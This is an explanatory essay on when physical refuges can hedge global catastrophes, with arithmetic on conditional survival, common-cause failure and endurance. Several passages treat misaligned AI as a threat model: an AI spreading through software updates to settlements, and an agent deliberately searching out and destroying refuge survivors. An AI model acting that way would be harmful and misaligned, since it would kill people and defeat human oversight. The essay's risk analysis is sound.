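# Which Catastrophes Physical Refuges Can Hedge, and Which Follow Humanity Anywhere

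## What a refuge is for

A refuge is a place where a group of people could survive a catastrophe that kills or ruins nearly everyone else, and from which they could later help rebuild. Some refuges have only been proposed, such as a permanently occupied shelter in an old mine or a self-sufficient town on Mars. Submarines at sea, remote islands, and peoples who keep away from the rest of the world already serve as refuges by accident. Researchers have argued since about 2007 over whether better refuges are worth building, and against which dangers.

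A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage across most of the world, whether or not humanity survives it, but authors disagree about how severe the damage must be. *Existential Risks* (Jebari, 2014) requires at least ten million deaths on at least two continents. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the term most commonly refers to the death of a tenth of the world's people within months to years, which today would be some 800 million. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), so it meets Jebari's definition but falls well short of the 10% threshold.

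Extinction means that no humans are left. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of permanent loss of most of what humanity could become, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A collapse that leaves survivors is therefore an existential catastrophe only if their descendants never recover, not if recovery takes a few thousand years.

### Why refuges barely change the death toll

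ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, most of them through famine after smoke dimmed the sun. Another modelling team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. On the higher estimate, a refuge that saves 150 people would lower the death toll by three parts in a hundred million, which makes it close to useless as a way of saving lives in a nuclear war.

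Now suppose someone releases a pathogen engineered to kill every human being, and it reaches everyone except those same 150 people. Their survival again barely changes the death toll, but it means the species still exists.

Failed recovery lies between these cases. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, scattered over the continents. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates extinction as a direct result of such a loss "fairly unlikely". But the survivors might still never rebuild an industrial society. A refuge might help here if it held the only group with food, tools, the right skills and some organisation in one place. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, thinks this possibility is worth more study.

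This is why Beckstead expects refuges to look poor on cost per life saved but possibly very good on cost per future generation allowed to exist. How much the second measure matters is a moral question. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, points out that someone who cared only about the number of deaths would see little difference between an event that kills 99% of people and one that kills 99.9%. Hanson considers extinction different because it also prevents every later generation. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of public views on extinction, describes the rival view that extinction is bad mainly because everyone now living would die, and so is not much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly all of them. Anyone who holds that view has little reason to pay for a refuge.

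### What separates a refuge from a shelter

Switzerland had blast shelters for more than 85% of its citizens by 1986. These could save millions of people in a limited war, but Jebari argues that they would do little to help the species survive. They were built for a different purpose, which was to get as many people as possible through the blast and the first fallout. Governments built other bunkers to keep themselves running. One of the American ones, Mount Weather, opened as an all-male facility, as Beckstead notes, so its occupants could not have repopulated the Earth on their own.

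A refuge must keep its people alive until the outside world is habitable again, and then enable them to rebuild. Jebari's version would house around 150 people of fertile age, with provisions for decades rather than months and the equipment to set up farms and workshops on the surface. Most importantly, it would always be occupied, because a microbe with a long enough incubation period can infect people who still feel healthy when they enter. If a shelter fills only after an alarm, its occupants may bring the disease in with them. Jebari proposes drafting residents as the United States drafts jurors, replacing them every year or so, and quarantining each new group for several weeks before it enters.

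*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) adds several qualities to the list, including secrecy, enough founders, and a way to watch the outside world to know when to come out. Some of these qualities conflict, since a refuge should be easy for its intended users to reach but hard for everyone else to find.

Beckstead uses "refuge" only for places designed for the purpose. A wider sense that includes places that happen to suit the purpose is more useful for comparing dangers, because a pathogen that cannot cross an ocean will not reach an island on the other side, whether or not anyone planned the island as a refuge.

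### Beckstead's three conditions

Beckstead treats the building of a refuge as a bet on three things:

1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive its initial impact.
3. They then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover, when the survivors outside could not manage it, at least not without them.

If any of these conditions fails, there is no special reason to fund the refuge. The chance that a refuge makes the difference is a product of several probabilities, so it shrinks quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, the people inside have a 50% chance of surviving it, and the survivors have a 10% chance of making the difference. The overall chance is then 1 in 2,000.

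The last condition is harder to meet than it looks because it depends on who survives outside the refuge, so a better refuge does not necessarily satisfy it. Suppose a pandemic spares a bunker and some of the hundred or more largely uncontacted peoples that Survival International counts. Humanity would have survived without the bunker. The bunker might still matter if its residents could bring back science and industry and the others never would, and Beckstead regards this as perhaps the most plausible case for refuges in a catastrophe that kills quickly. But this case rests on a contested reading of history, in which industrial society depended on a rare set of cultural practices and might never have arisen without them. Even people who grew up with those practices might not manage to rebuild it.

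Beckstead applies the test to one catastrophe at a time and leaves combinations to other researchers. This limits the analysis, because a refuge that could protect people through a pandemic might not protect them through a war that follows. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it realistic to expect some disasters to trigger others.

### Where the proposal came from

The modern proposal dates from 2007, when the economist Robin Hanson wrote the chapter on social collapse quoted above for a book on global catastrophic risks. Hanson imagined secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine, with some way to monitor the surface and block entry. A hundred people cannot run an industrial economy, and perhaps not even a farming one, so Hanson suggested filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful. He assumed one hundred survivors for the analysis,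 taking into account estimates that about seventy people founded the populations of Polynesia and of the Americas. On that assumption, humanity would regain its present population and productivity within twenty thousand years.

Jason Matheny took up the idea the same year in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. In the passage that Beckstead quotes, he says that building refuges on Earth may be more cost-effective than building them in space, and credits Hanson with proposing a refuge that permanently houses as few as 100 people. Jebari later complained that Hanson's shelters were not continuously manned. Hanson's 2007 text is vague enough to explain the disagreement. He describes people waiting inside until it is time to emerge, and perhaps rotating in from a protected region where they keep up their skills, but he never says the refuge must always be occupied.

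Jebari's argument for refuges draws on engineering. Engineers expect complicated systems to fail in ways they have not foreseen, so they add safety barriers. Each barrier should be able to stop the failure alone, and the barriers should be independent and differ in kind, so that whatever breaches one does not automatically breach the next. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, then walls, then soldiers with boiling oil, and finally a secret way out for the nobility. Jebari sees a refuge as such a barrier for the whole species, attractive mainly because nobody needs to know in advance what the catastrophe will be.

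Beckstead does not accept this last step. He argues that if refuges are of little use against nearly every sudden disaster anyone has described, they will probably be of little use against the undescribed ones too. Both positions have some merit. A barrier can work against dangers its designer never thought of, but only if it can stop them, and the list of known dangers is the only evidence available of how often it can.

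Beckstead's paper and the one by Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra both appeared in a 2015 special issue of the journal *Futures*. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, the issue was meant to be more practical than earlier collections. Baum and colleagues see much promise in refuges and work on design problems such as removing waste heat underground, but Beckstead very much doubts that the people in a refuge would ever be the only survivors of a period of intense destruction. Later work has mostly become more specific. The reading list on the EA Forum's *Refuges* page includes studies of aquatic refuges and of island nations in extreme pandemics, a 2022 workshop on shelters, and a 2024 cost estimate for shelters against "mirror" bacteria, hypothetical synthetic microbes that might evade the immune systems of people, animals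 and plants.

The case for settling Mars and other worlds has the same logic and hoped-for benefit as Jebari's case for refuges, so the two proposals compete for the same money. *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, calls the Earth a single point of failure and proposes separate reserves of civilisation, either off-world or in closed systems on Earth. Jebari thought space was the worse buy. Scaling up an optimistic estimate for a four-person lunar base gave about $700 billion for eighty people on the Moon, before any spending on self-sufficiency. For an underground refuge, Jebari's yardstick was an Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion, though Jebari allowed that the refuge might cost ten times as much.

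### Hedging and prevention

A hedge reduces the loss if a catastrophe happens but doesn't change its probability. Prevention, such as deflecting an asteroid or dismantling warheads, lowers the probability. A refuge is a hedge, like a lifeboat. Stockpiled grain is a different kind of hedge, since it can feed millions of people who have no refuge to go to.

Hanson offers a way to compare the two approaches. Let S be the severity of a disaster, measured by the number of people it would kill if there were no shortage of people, and let T be the world's population. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, the dead simply equal S until S reaches T, and then no one is left. Almost no disaster would end with humanity just above or just below the survival threshold, so there is little point in preparing for that situation, and prevention is the only thing worth buying. If people differ widely in their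 ability to resist, Hanson suggests a softer rule for the number of dead, D:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

For very severe events, the number of survivors, T − D, is then roughly T²/S. Doubling the severity halves the number of survivors rather than killing everyone, and many possible disasters end near the threshold.

In this second world hedging and prevention have an exchange rate. Deaths in war follow a power law, in Hanson's account: the chance of a war that kills more than s people falls in proportion to s raised to the power −0.41. Run through the softer rule, this makes the chance of ending up with fewer than s survivors proportional to s raised to the power 0.41. So if some measure halved the number of survivors that humanity needs in order to continue, the chance of extinction would drop to 0.5 raised to the power 0.41, or about 75% of what it was. Making such wars a quarter less frequent would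 achieve the same. (Hanson also equates a reduction from a thousand required survivors to ten with a fiftyfold cut in the rate of disasters; the same exponent gives a little under sevenfold.)

These figures are not reliable. No war in the data killed most of humanity, so the curve is a guess for wars of that size, and Hanson calls the whole analysis crude. The distinction between the two worlds is more useful. Refuges help only where some people can be made much harder to kill than others, which Hanson says might happen through factors such as distance, stockpiled wealth, health and military strength.

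Few people who write about refuges want them to replace prevention. Alexey Turchin labelled a 2016 map of refuges "Plan B". Beckstead conjectures that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, or testing ways to scale up food production in a crisis, would do more than refuges to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

### Three families of refuge

Bunkers and submarines put rock, steel or water between their occupants and the harm. Baum and colleagues regard complete isolation from the Earth's surface as the ideal, but this requires that everything the occupants use be inside already or made there.

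Islands and other remote communities rely on distance for protection, and their people live more or less ordinary lives. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Turchin and Green, 2019) examines existing islands as candidate refuges for different types of risk, timing and budget. Whole regions can also qualify. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) presents work by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams on Western Australia and China, two jurisdictions that showed a high capacity to isolate themselves in a pandemic. Western Australia is remote and thinly settled, while China has the longest land border in the world.

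No off-world settlement exists yet, but one on the Moon, on Mars or in a space habitat would be more distant than any refuge on Earth. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, considers a settlement supplied from Earth a credible development path, but says no one can yet predict when a settlement able to sustain its population without help from Earth would be completed. Only a settlement of the second kind would be a refuge from the loss of Earth, because deliveries would stop.

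No type of refuge protects against every catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues compared regions of the Earth against nuclear war, eruptions, impacts, pandemics and several ways of losing the electricity grid, and found no place resilient against all of them. Australia came closest, but it would still need trade and cooperation to continue. A mine that keeps out fallout may not help in a famine that outlasts its stores, and an island that closes its ports to a virus would still lose sunlight if the sky darkened worldwide. What has to be true of a catastrophe for being somewhere else to help?

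## How to tell whether separate places would be lost together

A refuge helps only if whatever kills everyone outside spares the people inside, or stops before the refuge's supplies run out. Conditional survival, or q, is the chance that the people in a refuge survive and carry on, given that everyone outside is dead.

### What one working refuge is worth

Let E be the event that everyone outside the refuge dies within some period, such as the next hundred years. A refuge that already works lowers the chance of human extinction over that period by

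P(E) × q

Turyshev gives this formula for a settlement on another world, where E is the irreversible loss of the population on Earth, but it also holds for a mine or an island. The formula is exact, and it doesn't assume that the refuge and the rest of the world fail independently, because q already accounts for any tendency to fail together.

It is easy to overestimate how much a refuge reduces the risk of extinction by using its ordinary survival rate instead of its chance of surviving a catastrophe that kills everyone outside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bunker has a 95% chance of lasting the century and that there is a 1% chance that everyone outside dies in that time. If half of the events bad enough to kill everyone outside would also kill the people in the bunker, q is 0.5 and the bunker cuts the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points. Multiplying 95% by 1% gives 0.95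 points, which is too high because the 95% comes almost entirely from futures in which nothing terrible happens.

E is also hard to bring about because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in. If a few hundred people on a remote island survive and have descendants, E has not happened. Anyone who also worries about failed recovery can widen E to include futures in which outsiders survive but never rebuild. Then q has to mean surviving and rebuilding, which restates Beckstead's third condition.

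*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar-looking figure for the chance of avoiding every existential outcome if AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. That figure is conditional on a catastrophe, whereas q is conditional on the loss of everyone else, so the two can differ greatly. If nearly all such catastrophes left millions alive and able to recover, and the rest left nobody, the paper's figure would be high and q would be zero. The paper also warns that its figure does not determine the total risk, because humanity could lose its future without any such catastrophe, through gradual and permanent disempowerment. P(E) × q leaves out those futures too.

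### A refuge that is not ready yet

Jebari's underground refuge and the self-sufficient town on Mars are both proposals, so neither would protect anyone for some years. Turyshev handles the delay with an integral:

Δp(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) q(t) dt

Here Δp(T) is the reduction in the chance of extinction over the next T years, f(t) is the probability density of everyone outside dying at time t, and q(t) is the probability that the refuge, in the state it has reached by then, survives if that happens. Until the refuge can keep people alive without help, q(t) is zero, so a disaster in those years adds nothing to Δp(T).

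In Turyshev's example, the chance of losing everyone on Earth is 1% over 100 years, at a constant rate. A settlement has no independent capability for the first 30 years and a q of 0.9 after that. About 0.7 points of the 1% fall in the remaining 70 years, so the reduction is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 percentage points. If the settlement were ready from the start, the reduction would be 0.90 points, so the delay removes almost a third of the benefit.

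A lower-quality refuge can therefore reduce risk as much as a better one if it is ready sooner. A bunker that is ready in 5 years with a q of only 0.7 would reduce the same risk by about 0.66 points, slightly more than the better but slower settlement. The bunker's advantage would grow if the danger came early. For example, if half of the 1% risk fell in the first 30 years, the settlement's contribution would drop to 0.45 points.

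Construction also has to start before the threat appears. Turyshev notes that a few years' warning is too short for a construction programme that takes decades, unless independent capacity already exists.

### Why more sites may not help

A single refuge can fail for reasons of its own, such as a fire, a crop disease or a murderous quarrel. Building several helps less if they have a common cause of failure, meaning a single event or shared fault that would destroy them all at once.

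Suppose there are N refuges and that everyone outside them has died. Let c be the probability that a common cause destroys every refuge. If it does not, let p be the probability that any given refuge fails anyway, independently of the others. The probability that all of them fail is

c + (1 − c) × p^N

and q for the whole group is 1 minus this figure. With p at 0.5, so that each refuge on its own is no better than a coin toss, the probability that nobody survives comes out as follows.

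| Probability of a common cause (c) | 1 site | 3 sites | 10 sites | Unlimited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With no common cause of failure (c = 0), ten mediocre refuges will almost certainly save someone between them. At c = 0.9, ten are barely better than one. Adding sites quickly brings the chance of total failure close to c but can never bring it below c. At c = 0.3, going from three sites to six lowers that chance from 0.39 to 0.31. Keeping three sites and reducing c to 0.2 lowers it to 0.30. Reducing c may only require giving the sites different designs, though it may also be impossible.

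The arithmetic also applies to layers of protection around a single population. *What are the odds?* (2025) criticises a model of AI risk that counts four layers of protection, arguing that there may be only two if the failure of one layer can bring down another. If each layer lets a disaster through half the time, four independent layers let through 1 in 16 disasters, but two let through 1 in 4.

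Turyshev gives an engineering example of how a rare shared fault can cancel most of the benefit of faster repair. A habitat relies on two repair robots, each of which breaks down on average once in five years, and it is in trouble only when both are broken at once. If the breakdowns are independent and each repair takes 48 hours, this happens at a rate of 0.00044 per year. Cutting the repair time to 6 hours lowers the rate to 0.000055, an eightfold improvement. Turyshev then adds a fault that disables both robots together on average once in a thousand years, a rate of 0.001 per year. Faster repair now lowers the total rate only from about 0.00144 to about 0.00106, a 1.36-fold improvement. Such a fault could have a mundane cause, and Turyshev suggests shared software, shared tools that nobody can reach, or a single charging station.

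c is much harder to learn than p. Fires and crop failures happen often enough to count, but the common causes that matter here have never happened, so a hundred refuges could run smoothly for fifty years and leave c almost as uncertain as before. The only way to estimate c is to ask, for each kind of catastrophe, how the harm would get from one place to the next.

### Six channels of harm

Two existing classifications provide much of the answer. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three ways a catastrophe that is already global could reach the last survivors. In a ubiquity risk, the threat is everywhere that people could plausibly live, like a deadly toxin dispersed through the atmosphere. In a vector risk, people carry the threat with them, like a disease that spreads before anyone feels ill. In an agency risk, somebody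 sets out to reach everyone. They dismiss the possibility of a disaster reaching everyone by chance, since that would take extraordinary bad luck. Their scheme also covers disasters that end the species indirectly, by ruining its habitat or removing some capability that society needs in the long run.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways a local failure can become worldwide: through natural processes that work on a global scale, through things that copy themselves (viruses, computer worms, some ideologies), and through networks that people have built, such as air travel and the internet.

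When comparing refuges, it helps to combine the two schemes and add faults that every community has from the start, and so do not need to spread from one to another.

| Channel | Examples | What could keep a separate place alive | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared air and climate | Soot from a nuclear war; dust from an eruption or asteroid impact; fallout | Food, air and energy that do not depend on conditions outside; being on another planet | Harm that outlasts the stores |
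| Contact between people | Natural and engineered pandemics | No arrivals, or a quarantine longer than the incubation period | One infected visitor, or an animal that carries the disease |
| Information links | Computer worms; hostile AI software; destructive ideologies | No connection, or machinery that incoming data cannot alter | A software update; a persuasive broadcast |
| Deliberate search | A group that wants everyone dead; a misaligned AI | Staying hidden or defended for as long as the search goes on | A searcher that can look everywhere |
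| Physical processes nothing can block | Vacuum decay; a reaction that converts all ordinary matter | Distance, if the process stops at one planet | A process that spreads through space |
| Faults every community carries | The same design defect; the same imported parts; the same dangerous technology | Different designs, local spares and the means to make more | Copying one design everywhere |

Seemingly unrelated disasters can share the first channel. Avin and colleagues observe that an asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all cause mass starvation by blocking sunlight. Growing food without sunlight would help against all three, whereas deflecting asteroids or reducing arsenals would each address only one.

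Refuge designs often overlook shared vulnerabilities. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, an essay about making risks less correlated, calls sealed ecosystems "mostly a red herring". In many catastrophes, refuges don't need to be cut off from the surrounding ecosystem, and most sealed ecosystems still depend on sunlight, which several catastrophes would take away.

People control contact between places, unlike shared air. A virus cannot reach an island on its own if nobody goes there, so c depends more on traffic than on distance. *Security Among The Stars*, a 2022 appraisal of space settlement, describes a trade-off between the economic viability of settlements and their security. Trade makes a settlement affordable, but it also lets a local disaster spread to other settlements. A settlement that depends on imports can die even if the disaster never reaches it.

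Some threats can travel between worlds as information, without a ship. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that a harmful ideology or a misaligned AI, meaning an AI that pursues goals its makers and the public did not intend and would reject, could spread this way at the speed of light. A base that is safe from every germ on Earth may still install software from Earth every week, and that software could carry such an AI.

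The formula for N sites fails, or is at least optimistic, when an agent deliberately searches for the refuges. A fire that destroys one refuge leaves the others' chances unchanged, but a searcher that finds one may find records of the rest there or work out what to look for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar point, that an agent bent on leaving no survivors can anticipate survivors' plans and respond to them. The value of p then rises with each refuge found, and hiding places that looked independent are not, because the same searcher threatens them all.

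Physical processes that nothing can block are the clearest case of c close to 1. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy every structure in its path. Humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that such events are rare, because nobody would be left to observe them in the places they had destroyed. But if they were frequent, almost all intelligent species would arise much earlier in the history of the universe than humans did. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* combines this reasoning with data on when planets formed, and concludes that cosmic disasters sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years, or no more than about one chance in ten million per century. A refuge is useless against vacuum decay, but that matters little if the hazard is this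 unlikely.

Faults shared by every community are perhaps the easiest way to miss that separate places could be lost together. Turyshev warns against treating identical backup units as even partly independent if the same contamination or software defect could disable them all. The same applies to whole towns. Ten settlements built to one plan, all needing the same electronic controllers from the same factory, could all fail if that factory closed.

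#### One catastrophe can use several channels

A single catastrophe can take more than one of these channels. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify nuclear war twice. In one scenario, a false alarm starts a war, and the resulting nuclear winter makes the planet unable to feed people. In the other, some people survive the war, but civilisation never recovers, and a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided later finishes it off. A refuge with ten years of food might be decisive in the first scenario. In the second, stored food would matter much less than its people's ability to rebuild an industrial society.

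Damage can also open a channel that was closed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two airliners on a runway at Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert to Tenerife. Because of the congestion, aircraft could no longer taxi and take off on separate routes, the precaution that would have kept them apart. Similarly, a war might force an island to accept refugees during a pandemic. Estimating c for each hazard separately will miss such cases.

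#### Different refuges for different channels

No single refuge has to be closed to every channel. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* proposes a thought experiment in which we design, for each catastrophe, the cheapest city that would probably survive if the disaster struck everywhere else, and whose own destruction would probably leave everyone else alive. A city designed for pandemics would strictly limit immigration and imports, and might earn its living from software rather than tourism or trade in goods. A city designed for nuclear war could leave its borders open, but it would need food that does not depend on the sun and good enough relations with the nuclear powers that none of them targets it.

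The pandemic city might starve in a nuclear winter and the other might catch the plague, but humanity would get through both disasters if the survivors of the first had time to resettle the emptied city before the second. The essay also suggests that many towns could each try a different cheap precaution, instead of relying on one expensive refuge. In the notation above, this accepts a higher p in return for more sites and a lower c. That seems a sensible trade for hazards where nobody knows what a good refuge looks like.

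### Beckstead's sorting

Beckstead starts from a list of disasters that appear in the main books and papers on global catastrophe. He sorts them by how much damage they do and how long the damage lasts, asks whether a refuge could plausibly matter in each case, and quickly rules out most of them.

Some catastrophes are so destructive that the people in a refuge would die with everyone else, which Beckstead calls "overkill". These include alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere, physics disasters, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might be living in.

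Other disasters are not destructive enough. Hanson had included earthquakes and hurricanes, assuming that earthquake sizes follow a power law with no upper limit. Beckstead replies that rock breaks under enough pressure, which limits earthquakes to not much more than magnitude 9.6. Chile had an earthquake of about that size in 1960, and it was nowhere near a global catastrophe.

A third group of catastrophes lasts too long for a refuge to help. Beckstead puts climate change, gamma-ray bursts and supernovae in this group, because a refuge does nothing to fix an environment that stays ruined.

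That leaves two kinds of disaster in which a refuge might help: a global food crisis and a social collapse. In a food crisis, a refuge's stores would add very little to the world's grain, livestock and fish. But there might be enough food for only some people, and fighting or equal sharing might leave no one with enough to live. A secret, isolated refuge would escape both. Beckstead is not sure it would be the only place to do so, since an armed group could also survive by seizing and holding some grain elevators. In a social collapse, he expects more than 1 person in 10,000 to survive and most houses, farms and mines to remain, so the refuge's advantage would be its organisation rather than its supplies.

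These verdicts correspond to the factors in P(E) × q. If a disaster is too destructive, c is close to 1, so q is close to zero. If it is not destructive enough, P(E) is close to zero. If the harm lasts longer than the refuge can survive without outside supplies, q is again close to zero. Food crises and social collapses are the cases where neither factor is obviously negligible, though in a social collapse E has to include survivors who never rebuild.

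On this framing, some of the verdicts look less final. Whether a disaster lasts too long depends on the refuge. A bunker with five years of food can't protect people from permanent damage, but a self-sufficient community, one that can replace everything essential, including the machines that make other things, might survive it. Climate change may not belong with the long disasters. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Toby Ord and William MacAskill both judge the direct risk of extinction from it to be very low, which would make it a case of small P(E). Other researchers think its worst outcomes remain dangerously underexplored.

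The overkill group mixes two channels, which is a different problem. A reaction that converts all the matter in the planet kills the people in a mine wherever the mine is. A hostile AI kills them only if it looks for them, finds them and can get in, or if it makes the planet uninhabitable. Beckstead says only that such powerful forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what an AI would want and be able to do, and it needs its own argument.

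### Correlation across planets

Supporters of space settlement often argue that humanity would be safer living in more than one place. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that humanity has a good chance of surviving indefinitely if the number of settled places keeps growing and a disaster in one doesn't make disasters in the others more likely.

*Mitigating x-risk through modularity* illustrates how this can work with certain butterflies that live in small groups in separate meadows and fly poorly. A storm or a plant disease can wipe out any group, and every group eventually dies out. But now and then the wind carries a butterfly to an empty meadow, where it starts a new group. The species persists as long as new groups form faster than old ones die out. The researcher Anders Sandberg has built a similar model for civilisations spread across the stars, in which some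 settlements die and others refill the gaps. In this model, humanity lasts a very long time under fairly reasonable assumptions about the rate of resettlement. However, the model assumes that the dangers facing each settlement are fully independent, so it leaves out disasters that would strike all the settlements at once.

Ord objects to this assumption. He considers the risks of disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values to be "correlated across different planets", as quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. If one of them strikes a planet, it is somewhat more likely to strike the others. He considers a few risks, including unaligned AI and vacuum collapse, to be almost completely correlated, so if one of them affects one planet, it will probably affect all of them. Some writers dispute how far this is true of AI. Ord concludes that settling space would help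 by removing the uncorrelated risks, but would not be nearly enough.

Separate refuges offer some protection even when their risks are correlated, though less as the correlation rises. So Ord's further claim, that the eggs-in-one-basket argument applies only to statistically independent risks, is too strong if it means that refuges can't hedge correlated risks at all. With c at 0.3, three coin-toss refuges still give humanity a 61% chance of surviving the loss of everyone else, compared with 35% for one. A second planet would offer some protection from a tyranny on the first, even if tyrannies tend to spread.

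But Ord is right about indefinite survival. If common causes had a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of destroying every settlement at once, humanity could expect to last no more than about 1,000 centuries, however many worlds it settled. That limit would be lower if new settlements brought new dangers. The two sides are mostly answering different questions, since a partly correlated risk can be well worth hedging this century even if it rules out permanent safety.

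### Adding up several hazards

A refuge faces many hazards at once, with a different q for each. Everyone outside can be lost only once, so the benefits simply add:

total reduction = P(E₁)q₁ + P(E₂)q₂ + P(E₃)q₃ + …

where P(E₁) is the chance that the first hazard is the one that kills everyone outside. Take three hazards over a century, with figures chosen only to make the arithmetic clear.

| Hazard | Chance that it kills everyone outside | q | Reduction in extinction risk |
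|---|---|---|---|
| Darkened sky | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.08 points |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.24 points |
| Misaligned AI | 3.0% | 0.01 | 0.03 points |
| Total | 3.5% | | 0.35 points |

These refuges work well against darkness and disease, but they remove only a tenth of the total risk. Making them perfect against both hazards would raise the reduction to 0.53 percentage points, or about 15% of the total. Lowering the chance of the AI catastrophe by a fifth, from 3% to 2.4%, would reduce the total by 0.6 points without any refuges.

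The ranking depends strongly on the probabilities in the first column, and experts disagree about them by large factors. For engineered pandemics alone, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two researchers who call the likelihood of extinction "extremely low", while Ord's estimate for the coming century is as high as 1 in 30. If the AI hazard had the same 0.1% probability as the darkened sky, the total risk would be 0.6%, and the same refuges would remove more than half of it.

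Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the chance of extinction from any hazard as the product of three probabilities: that a catastrophe starts, that it grows to a global scale, and that it then kills everyone. Halving any of the three halves the product, so their rule is to spend money where halving is cheapest. A probability close to 100% is usually expensive to halve. For a hazard with q near zero, the third probability stays close to 100%, which favours spending on prevention.

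Still, even a small q matters when the hazard is large. If refuges could survive a misaligned AI one time in ten rather than one in a hundred, they would reduce the risk in the example by another 0.27 points, which is more than they reduce it by protecting against the pandemic.

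## How long bunkers, submarines and remote communities can last cut off

A refuge has to outlast the harm outside, so its q depends on its endurance, meaning how long its occupants can live without outside supplies. Endurance ranges from about three months for a submarine on patrol to no fixed limit for a community that lives off its own land.

### The endurance rule

Turyshev gives a rule for each essential item in a space settlement, and it works equally well for a bunker:

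endurance = (usable stock − minimum stock) ÷ net daily shortfall

The minimum stock is the amount that must be kept in reserve, such as seed grain for the first harvest after the doors open. The net daily shortfall is what people use or lose each day, minus what they make or recycle. The refuge lasts until its first essential item runs out, so a refuge with ten years of food and two years of air filters lasts two years.

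*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) puts the minimum daily ration at 600 grams of dry rice per person, which provides about 2,100 kilocalories. At that rate, a thousand people would eat 0.6 tonnes a day, or about 2,200 tonnes in ten years, enough to slightly overfill an Olympic swimming pool. Rice alone would leave them short of vitamins, so the store would need other foods too.

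Suppose the refuge holds 2,200 tonnes and keeps 200 of them for seed. The other 2,000 tonnes last about 3,300 days, or nine years. If indoor gardens supply half the food, the same store lasts 18 years. If they supply all of it, the refuge can last until its lamps or pumps fail.

Turyshev points out that a refuge must also be able to notice, isolate and repair a fault before the affected stock runs out. A pressure leak in a sealed habitat leaves minutes for this, a fault in the air plant leaves hours or days, and a failed crop leaves months. The refuge must then rebuild its reserve before the next failure. If a wastewater plant is down for 10 days in every 35, it has to treat 35 days of sewage in the 25 days it works, so it must treat sewage 1.4 times as fast as it arrives. At 1.2 times, five days' worth would be left over in every cycle, so a bigger tank would only delay the overflow.

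### What runs out before the food

Food may matter little to how long a submarine refuge can last. Turchin and Green consider an Ohio-class submarine, which Jebari used as a benchmark for the cost of a refuge. They imagine replacing its 24 missiles, which weigh 59 tons each, with supplies. At 5 kilograms per person per day, covering food, medicine, clothing and spare parts, the supplies could last a crew of 155 for five years. The same weight of rice alone would feed them for about 40 years.

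Turchin and Green estimate that a submarine could last about five years without an overhaul in port, even though its reactor can run for 15 to 20 years on one load of fuel. Barnacles and corrosion damage the hull, and the machinery needs work that crews can do only in a dock. No navy is known to have kept a submarine underwater for longer than about three months. A refuge submarine might last longer than a military one, since it could sit still near its home port and surface once the air outside was safe.

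#### Air and water

Anyone with electricity and water can make oxygen. Removing carbon dioxide is harder. Turchin and Green write that submarines typically remove it with chemicals they cannot renew, so a stay of several years would take many tons of them. Plants can also remove it if there is room for them. A bunker can instead draw air from outside, but then how long it lasts depends on its filters and fans.

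Submarines distil fresh water from the sea. On land, *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* (2024) recommends old aquifers, because surface water can take more than a century to reach them in any quantity. At Camp Century, a base beneath the Greenland ice, the US Army laboratory USAERDL found that wells melted into the glacier normally gave clean drinking water without further treatment.

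#### Power and waste heat

The equipment and people inside a bunker give off heat. A submarine loses its heat to the sea, which averages about 6°C. Rock conducts heat poorly and gets about 25°C warmer with every kilometre of depth, so a kilometre down it can be 40°C or more. Turchin and Green conclude that a bunker deeper than a kilometre would be extremely difficult to build, especially if it could not use the surface for cooling.

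#### Spare parts and medicine

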